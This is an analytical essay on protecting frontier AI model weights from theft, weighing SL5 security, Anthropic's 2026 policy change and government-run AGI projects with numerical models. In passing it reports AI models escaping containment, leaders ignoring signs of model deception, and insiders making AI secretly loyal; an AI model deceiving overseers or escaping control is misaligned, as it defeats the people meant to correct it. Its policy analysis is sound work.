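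- Suppliers provide AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or tampers with the chip itself.

The limit on outgoing data helps explain both why such security might work and why it would be inconvenient. The draft does not set a number, but suppose the weights take up five terabytes and the hardware lets out one million bits a second. Copying the weights would take about 15 months, and they would have lost most of their value by then. The same connection could carry around 20,000 words of text a second, more than enough for a team of people reading the model's answers. But if 10,000 copies of the model were doing research, each could send out only about two words a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

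Developers can't yet buy everything on the list. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so developers have to press for them early. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about physical media might also make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought that fully achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

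Even the target date for SL5 may be too late. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, developers would reach SL5 at least a year after training the first models that most needed it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's experience is the best public evidence of what a leading developer thinks it would have to give up for this kind of security. Before February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy implied that it would pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of danger before the matching protections were ready. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, people generally understood those protections to include security against state-backed thieves. GovAI equates this standard with SL4. The policy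 also let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. In February 2026 Karnofsky saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers in that time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. Anthropic might, for instance, offer its models only in very limited settings. He thought Anthropic would be wrong to do this alone, but that it might be worthwhile if the whole industry did the same. His ten-company argument supports this view, since one company would bear the full burden of securing itself while thieves targeted its competitors instead.

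Karnofsky also described a less obvious drawback. Declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic into a damaging pause, so he felt great pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its protections were nearly good enough. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a security requirement that a company can't realistically meet gives it a reason to underestimate the danger, and in the simple model that would be part of C.

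Anthropic's new policy recommends security at about SL4 for the whole industry, but no longer commits the company to it. Anthropic does promise to research defenses against the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of its AI development, which AI systems will search for spies, disloyal insiders and tampering. GovAI points out that the company kept all of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protections if the cost was comparable.

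GovAI disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. It still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If the ten-company argument is right, weaker commitments would be harmful, because protection against theft is most valuable when every company has it.

Anthropic has since tried to find out how much extreme security would slow it down. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks and limited remote connections. In May the company postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on more ordinary improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

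By October it was more optimistic. It had built the prototype, tested how working in it affected productivity, and begun adding the necessary controls to its real systems. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had put little effort into the corresponding physical security, and it has not published how much productivity it lost in the tests. Running a finished model in isolation is also much easier than moving a whole research programme onto an isolated network. The results suggest that some parts of extreme security may be closer than Karnofsky expected, but they do not show that a company could adopt all of it without a long slowdown.

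### Slower research

Most of the expected slowdown comes from small obstacles. Researchers have to wait for approval before they run an experiment or use a new tool. They can't take large sets of results out of an enclave because the results could reveal something about the weights. Fewer colleagues know enough about a project to notice its mistakes, and some researchers may leave for a company with fewer restrictions.

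Protecting research methods as well would be far more disruptive. At the fourth of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define, a company checks what its researchers post on social media, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report some relationships. At the fifth, it bans remote work on the most sensitive methods, may house staff on site, and lets nobody work in more than one of the most secret compartments. The last rule could be especially harmful because progress in AI often comes from combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed strongly about whether such measures were worthwhile, but both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious.

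A slowdown can use up the lead that the security was supposed to protect. If one careful developer adopts the measures alone and works 20% more slowly, it needs 15 months to do 12 months' work, and in that time it would lose a three-month lead over a rival working at full speed. If every developer adopted the same measures and slowed down equally, the lead would survive and society would have more time to prepare for powerful AI. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count the extra time as a benefit, and for them C might even be negative.

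Safety research may suffer more than other research. Much of it consists of probing the newest models for flaws, which works best when many people have wide access. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights themselves, so they would have to work inside an enclave and get every program approved first. If a year of safety research lowers the danger by about 40%, as Gan assumes, a C of 0.03 corresponds to losing about six months of that research. Security would cause that loss if it halved a safety team's speed for a year, so the value in the example is not obviously too high. A developer could reduce the loss by giving safety researchers priority for places in the enclaves.

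Preventing theft is no longer the only reason to accept some of this slowdown. OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet because of its own models' behaviour, not because of thieves. A developer that isolates its network to contain its AI has already accepted part of the slowdown that SL5 would cause, so only the additional slowdown should count against the measures that stop theft.

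### Less outside scrutiny

Extreme security would also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's work. Under the draft standard, a visiting tester without the highest level of vetting could enter the protected rooms only with an escort, who would log everything the visitor did. Unlike models on sale, the most sensitive models would not be available to testers over the internet. Developers would have good reason to publish less. Anthropic already removes some passages from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current defences.

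The secrecy that comes with extreme security can hide carelessness as well as protect the weights. If outsiders can't see how a developer runs its models, they are less likely to discover its mistakes or press it to correct them, which may raise the risk from the developer itself. Fewer people could also notice if those in charge misused the model, which is more worrying when a government runs the project.

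A developer could bring some of the scrutiny inside by embedding independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic has committed to doing this and to giving the evaluators more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence. At SL5 the evaluators would presumably have to pass the same vetting as the staff, so the company or the government would have some say in who could check the company's work.

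### Brundage's case for protecting the weights

Brundage gives the most direct reply to this pessimism. CSIS's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* describes him as an independent policy researcher and former head of policy research at OpenAI. He uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who believe that nobody can protect AI from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their argument, including that companies compete too closely for any of them to accept a measure that halved its speed. He also agrees that requiring government security clearances would shut out the many foreign citizens on whom American AI companies depend.

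Brundage would reserve the strictest security for the weights file. The file is huge, and almost nobody needs to handle it directly, including most of the developer's own researchers. They need to send the model questions, read its answers and sometimes adjust it, and software can let them do this without giving them the file. Several people would have to approve any transfer out of the data centre, equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only approved kinds of data, and skilled testers would repeatedly try to break in. The developer could tighten or relax these rules according to how sensitive each model was.

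He offers two precedents for keeping something both secure and usable. One is nuclear weapons, which governments guard closely but must be able to launch at short notice. The other is the small set of secret cryptographic keys that secure websites depend on, which billions of people rely on every day but almost nobody can access.

Neither cryptographic keys nor nuclear weapons are a close match for a frontier model. A cryptographic key is tiny and performs one simple task, while a frontier model runs on thousands of chips and its developers keep changing it. The nuclear precedent fits Brundage's narrower aim better than it fits SL5 as a whole. Governments have generally kept their bombs out of terrorists' hands, but the Soviet Union obtained the design of the first American bomb. Brundage likewise expects protecting most research secrets to cost too much. He thinks this is tolerable because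 a secret is useful only to someone with enough computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. This argument is more reassuring about small states than about China.

Brundage and Karnofsky reach different conclusions, but both think that no company can afford full protection on its own in the near future. Brundage wants governments, philanthropists and companies to share the cost of developing better chip security features and free software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. If this worked, it would also help with the ten-company problem, because less wealthy developers could adopt the same protection.

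Work published since then partly supports Brundage. The draft SL5 standard relies on much the same idea of a vault with a narrow exit, and Anthropic has begun to test isolated systems. But the chips he hoped for still have important gaps, and nobody has publicly shown that a developer can do frontier research this way at an acceptable speed.

More limited protection would also be a safer choice for someone who does not know how large the safety gap is. Suppose that guarding only the weights cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points and added a risk of 0.01, while the full programme cut it by 50 points and added a risk of 0.03.

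| Thief and type of risk | Net benefit of the full programme | Net benefit of guarding only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless thief, added risk | 0.112 | 0.047 |
| Reckless thief, replaced risk | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Thief as careful as the developer, added risk | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| Thief as careful as the developer, replaced risk | −0.020 | −0.006 |

With these numbers, guarding only the weights loses more than half of the full programme's benefit when that programme is worth having on an added-risk view, but does much less harm than the full programme when it isn't.

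Developers can also introduce extreme security in stages. Building shielded rooms and asking chip makers for new features costs money but hardly slows current research. The worst delays begin only when researchers have to move their work inside. A developer that had made these preparations could put off that move until it was close to building a model that no competitor could match, when preventing a theft would do the most good. Even under the task force's plan, it would still have to decide six months in advance, before it knew for certain what the model could do.

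## Government-secured AI projects

If companies can't afford extreme security, a government could provide it. Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for this in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to bring the leading companies into one national programme by about 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. The researchers need not become government employees. The companies might be government contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and might merge more or less voluntarily.

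### From top state spies to a state project

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for such a project, but thinks security alone would be enough. His security argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI far beyond human ability would give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage.
2. China's intelligence services will therefore make stealing it their top priority.
3. A private company probably can't withstand that, because the defence needs help from US intelligence agencies, invasive vetting and monitoring of staff, and physical protection for the data centres.
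4. The government should therefore take charge of the work.

Step 3 is consistent with RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. But that help doesn't require a state project, since a government could also protect several companies and leave them in charge of their own research.

The most detailed support for step 3 comes from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former state hackers and AI researchers. Some of the problems they describe are beyond any company:

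- **Sabotage:** a special forces operator thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and its head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. A developer in a race would have to move its work to a less secure site, where spies could steal the weights.
- **Suppliers:** Chinese factories make parts for most transformer substations, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the chips that monitor servers. Either kind of part could hide a backdoor, and replacing the suppliers would take years.
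- **Counterintelligence:** the security specialists insisted that defence works only alongside offensive operations against the spies. A company can't lawfully carry those out.

Harris and Harris also say that insiders told them earlier that states were regularly stealing model weights from leading companies. If so, the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is badly misleading. But the insiders are anonymous, and Harris and Harris publish no evidence that would let anyone check the claim.

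The official proposal for a national project is based on a different argument. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies national priority. The recommendation does not mention theft, and the case for it would be the same even if nobody could steal a model. A project built only to win a race might spend little on security.

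### The comparisons the argument needs

A government project that prevents theft generally reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it is safer than the thief and not much less safe than the companies it replaces. Advocates say more about the first condition, but offer little evidence for it. Aschenbrenner writes that private companies' precautions "won't even matter" after a theft, because everyone will depend on those of China and North Korea. In a footnote about publishing models openly, he assumes that China would be less cautious. If China were as careful as the companies, depending on its precautions would carry no more risk of accidents than depending on theirs.

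Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. His preference about who should hold power is not evidence of which government would have fewer accidents.

The comparison with the companies matters because a government project changes who develops the AI as well as who can steal it. The simple model counts any extra danger from putting a government in charge as part of C, the risk that security itself adds. If the project cut the chance of theft by 50 percentage points and the thief was as careful as the developer, the project would break even at a C of 6.3 points with added risk, but only one point with replaced risk. A project slightly more dangerous than the companies could therefore cancel the whole benefit of stopping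 the thief.

### Whether a government would be as careful

Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. They thought frontier AI moved too fast and required quicker decisions about people and money than a department could make. Harris and Harris therefore want the government to oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command at a high level, while companies do the technical work. They suggest the Department of Energy as the owner because it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security.

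These doubts are about competence and speed more than caution. A slow project might spend more time on safety tests, or it might lose its lead and then hurry. The specialists' opinions are also predictions, since no government has run a project of this kind.

A national project would not have to be very safe to be safer than the companies. Many insiders told Harris and Harris that their leaders would not act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release new abilities. Twelve current or former researchers mostly put the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI at between 10% and 80%. The containment failures at leading companies in 2026 give these complaints some support. But a national project would probably hire many of the same researchers and use the same methods. Harris and Harris also expect it to face similar pressure to use its AI before anyone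 has solved the control problem.

Aschenbrenner argues that companies have commercial reasons to cut corners and would struggle to agree to slow down. He admits he is not confident a government project would be competent, and his own account of the atomic bomb gives some reason for doubt. The first US uranium committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and it later ignored a British report that a bomb was achievable.

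A better precedent is the system that US agencies introduced in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that within a year, the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This suggests that governments can build good emergency procedures when they try. Neither example shows how carefully a government would test a model it badly wanted to use, so we can't say whether a national project would be safer than the companies.

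### Forethought's analysis of one project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the most thorough comparison of a single project with several, covering racing, theft and the concentration of power. They describe the research note as rough and updated it in March 2025.

A merger would remove competition between Western companies, which would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

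A government-secured project could ease or worsen the race with China. Combining all Western computing power might speed up American progress, giving the United States a longer lead and more time to pause near the end, but bureaucracy and less varied research might slow it down. China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to obstruct the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find a pause harder to defend even with a comfortable lead.

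A single project has fewer security systems whose failure could allow theft, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. It is also a more tempting target, so China might attack it sooner and with more resources, before the defences were ready. A large project could have more weak points than the companies it replaced, for example if three companies with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000.

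In the previous section's hypothetical example, three companies that each had a 30% chance of having their weights stolen had a 66% chance of at least one theft. If government help cut each company's chance to 10%, the combined chance would fall to 27%. A single project with the same protection would have a 10% chance, so China's extra effort against a single project would have to nearly triple that chance to cancel the advantage of having only one target.

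Hadshar and Davidson don't estimate the size of this effect, but they think a merger is more likely to keep weights from weaker actors than from China, which is highly capable and unusually motivated to respond. If they are right, a single project helps least against the main thief SL5 is meant to stop.

Commenters on the note objected to its comparison of theft risks. At any given date, a merged project would probably have a more capable model than separate companies would, so spies would want it more. But the harm from theft depends on what the stolen model can do, so it is fairer to compare how likely a thief is to get an equally capable model from one project or from several companies. The model would then be equally useful to the thief in both cases, and the project would guard it better. If a merger also makes dangerous models arrive sooner, that is a separate drawback.

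The reply conceded that the original reasoning was somewhat confused, but did not accept that China's motivation would be the same. China would see a national project as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate, and might try harder to steal even an identical model. The commenter who objected also expected this reaction. The remaining disagreement is about how much China would learn from the announcement that it could not already see in the models.

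A second commenter doubted that earlier attacks would do much harm, because early models are neither very dangerous nor able to automate AI research. That is reassuring only if strong security is in place before models become either. Companies' slow progress towards SL5 makes this doubtful, with or without a merger.

Hadshar and Davidson's overall conclusion is that nobody should be confident about whether centralising would be good. Their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because concentrated power is dangerous and the benefits for racing and security are probably small. They list several ways they could be wrong:

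- Several companies may turn out to be impossible to secure well enough.
- Regulation may fail to slow a race between companies.
- China may lack the chips to speed up in response.
- A single project may have reliable safeguards against abuse of power that nobody has designed yet.
- AI takeover or the spread of dangerous weapons may be so likely that these risks outweigh concentrated power.

The last point matters because they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Greenblatt estimates it at about 45% for roughly today's world. Someone who accepts the higher figure has more reason to tolerate a powerful project, but only if the project would reduce that risk.

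They also reject Aschenbrenner's main claim, that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it. A government that wants close control can use contracts and partnerships instead of a merger.

### Concentrated power and coups

Hadshar and Davidson fear a single project because no Western rival could match its models or expose its misconduct. Insiders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves, since fewer outside experts could detect it. The project and the government would also be less independent of each other. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell access to its best AI, so the rest of society would have weaker tools for resisting the project.

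Aschenbrenner has a similar fear, that the head of a private company with superintelligent AI could overthrow the US government, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He compares the AI to nuclear weapons, which society keeps under elected control rather than distributing them among companies to balance the state. He argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the AI companies' governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

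Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a chief executive would not need employees' cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. This undermines part of his argument, because AI could also replace the soldiers and officials he relies on to restrain a president by refusing to cooperate. Harris and Harris recognise the problem and warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

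The proposed remedy is a chain of command modelled partly on the one for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions, instructions given to the AI would be checked, and leaders who seem compromised could be removed. But checks take time, and security limits how many people can know enough to object. Having several companies develop AI spreads power more widely, although one company could still pull far ahead.

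### The risk of provoking sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that rival states would not let an American project finish. A rival that expected the United States to gain a monopoly on power would have good reason to attack, whether or not the project could control its AI. It might damage training runs covertly or destroy data centres. Better safety practice would therefore not remove the reason to attack, since China would fear a well-controlled superintelligence at least as much as one that might escape.

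Hendrycks and his co-authors also doubt that such a project could recruit well, because many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries and many others would fail to get security clearances. They consider SL5 remarkably daunting and arguably much less important than stopping insiders, criminals and terrorists with SL3 or SL4. This is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's view. They expect the threat of mutual sabotage to restrain the major powers, so they mainly want security to keep dangerous models away from groups that nobody can deter.

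Harris and Harris agree that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project, because of the electricity it would use, and that China would try to disrupt it. But they argue that a private company on the verge of superintelligence would provoke much the same response and have less protection. This seems right about the later stages. However, a government announcement could still lead China to attack earlier, while China might take longer to become alarmed by a company that mostly sells software.

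Other critics question whether sabotage would be a reliable deterrent. A cyberattack might disable a data centre for only days or weeks, and a developer could spread its work among dozens of sites or put a cluster underground. A rival also might not recognise the dangerous moment in time. If these critics are right, a national project is less likely to fail but also has less reason to be cautious.

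### Making a central project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is wise, but warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving development to the companies. She proposes seven safety features, drawing on interviews with experts:

- Technical staff must report results at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. They can also register dissent anonymously.
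- The project halts at set levels of risk. At each formal checkpoint, staff have to make a positive case that continuing is safe.
- A board of technical experts has legal authority from Congress to block new training runs.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as war, stolen weights or an internal power grab.
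- Researchers develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The board decides how far AI may take over research, with more oversight as the work speeds up.

Few of these features exist with comparable legal force at any company, so a project that had them all might well be safer than the companies. The plan for stolen weights is also sensible, because security could fail.

Making the rules last is difficult. Hadshar and Davidson point out that checks inside a single project are a matter of policy, so its leaders could drop them, whereas a company that faces competitors can't simply decide to stop competing. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it is extremely powerful. A board with authority from Congress is a better safeguard than a voluntary promise, but it works only if Congress can still enforce that authority.

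One suggestion would limit the project's power from the start. The project would only train the basic models and test them for safety, then share slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would preserve some competition, but each company holding the weights would be another target for thieves.

### State security for several companies

A government can also provide security without running the research. Harris and Harris recommend that the National Security Agency work directly with all the leading American companies on their defences, including regular test attacks, even if the United States never starts a national project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the government could supply strong security or require it. They expect companies to comply because AGI would be worth so much to them.

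A security requirement could change companies' incentives as well as their abilities. In an interview with Harris and Harris, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the threat but expected little punishment for poor security and feared losing the race if it slowed down to improve. If that guess is right, companies need a rule that binds all of them more than they need a government project. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest models to protect them from theft, though it does not specify SL5.

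This middle course also addresses Karnofsky's objection that a thief who can't steal one company's weights will steal another's, because the government can secure every leading developer at once and none would fall behind the others by complying. But foreign competitors would not slow down, and the government would have to guard several sites instead of one.

If the government secured private AI projects, the companies would still race each other, and their leaders would still control very powerful AI. If intelligence agencies vetted the staff and guarded the buildings, the state would also gain influence over who could work on AI and who could report misconduct. That danger is smaller than it would be if the government owned the only project, and independent inspectors with their own right of access would reduce it further.

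### US policy in late 2026

American AI policy in autumn 2026 relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

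The task force has 120 days, so its recommendations may not arrive until about February 2027. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force's members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. The Commerce Department was already reviewing top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary scheme. Officials otherwise rely heavily on outside audits and reports to company boards, which they believe carry serious consequences under securities law.

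Much of this is hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Some of the secret work could involve protecting model weights.

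These arrangements are much closer to the middle course than to Aschenbrenner's project, but a voluntary model review does not oblige a company to stop foreign spies. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the US government might buy shares in these companies. That would give it a financial interest in them but would not by itself oblige them to improve their security.

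One objection to a national project is that it would show China that Washington considers AI strategic. The new task force weakens this objection, because putting the head of US intelligence in charge of AI policy is already a clear sign of that. A merger would still raise the stakes, but it would reveal less about American intentions than it would have in 2024.

### How each option fares as the gap changes

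We can compare these options with the simple model by extending the invented example of three companies. Without state help, the chance that a thief steals at least one model is 66%. If the government secures all three companies, that chance falls to 27%, but the security adds a risk of 0.03. A single government project lowers the chance to 10%. The table includes two versions of this project. One adds a risk of 0.05, because the government is less careful than the companies or misuses its power. The other adds only 0.01, perhaps because it ends the race between the companies. Each figure in the table is the net benefit compared with leaving the companies as they are.

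| Thief and type of risk | State secures three companies | One project, more dangerous than the companies | One project, safer than the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless thief, added risk | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.148 |
| Reckless thief, replaced risk | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Thief as careful as the developer, added risk | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Thief as careful as the developer, replaced risk | −0.022 | −0.039 | 0.001 |
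| More careful thief, added risk | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.026 |
| More careful thief, replaced risk | −0.033 | −0.054 | −0.014 |

With a large safety gap, every option is better than doing nothing, though two are only barely better with replaced risk. With no gap, securing the companies and running the more dangerous project are about equally worthwhile with added risk, and both are harmful with replaced risk. If the thief would be more careful than the developer, only the safer project is worth having, and only with added risk.

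The two versions of the project differ by 0.04 in every row. With replaced risk, that is as large as the difference between a reckless thief and one as careful as the developer. A government project that is clearly safer than the companies can therefore be justified without a safety gap, but most of that justification has little to do with theft. The case for a project that is no safer than the companies depends on the gap about as much as the case for any other form of extreme security.

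The figures are also based on the assumption that theft is less likely from one project than from three protected companies. If China's extra effort raised the project's chance of theft from 10% to 27%, then in every row the more dangerous project would be worse than securing the companies.

The table leaves out deliberate attacks by the thief and the value of keeping the United States ahead. State security for several companies would also help with both, and it would be easier to undo than a merged project. A government that found it had overestimated the danger from thieves could relax a security rule, but breaking up a merged project would mean taking power away from the people who ran it.
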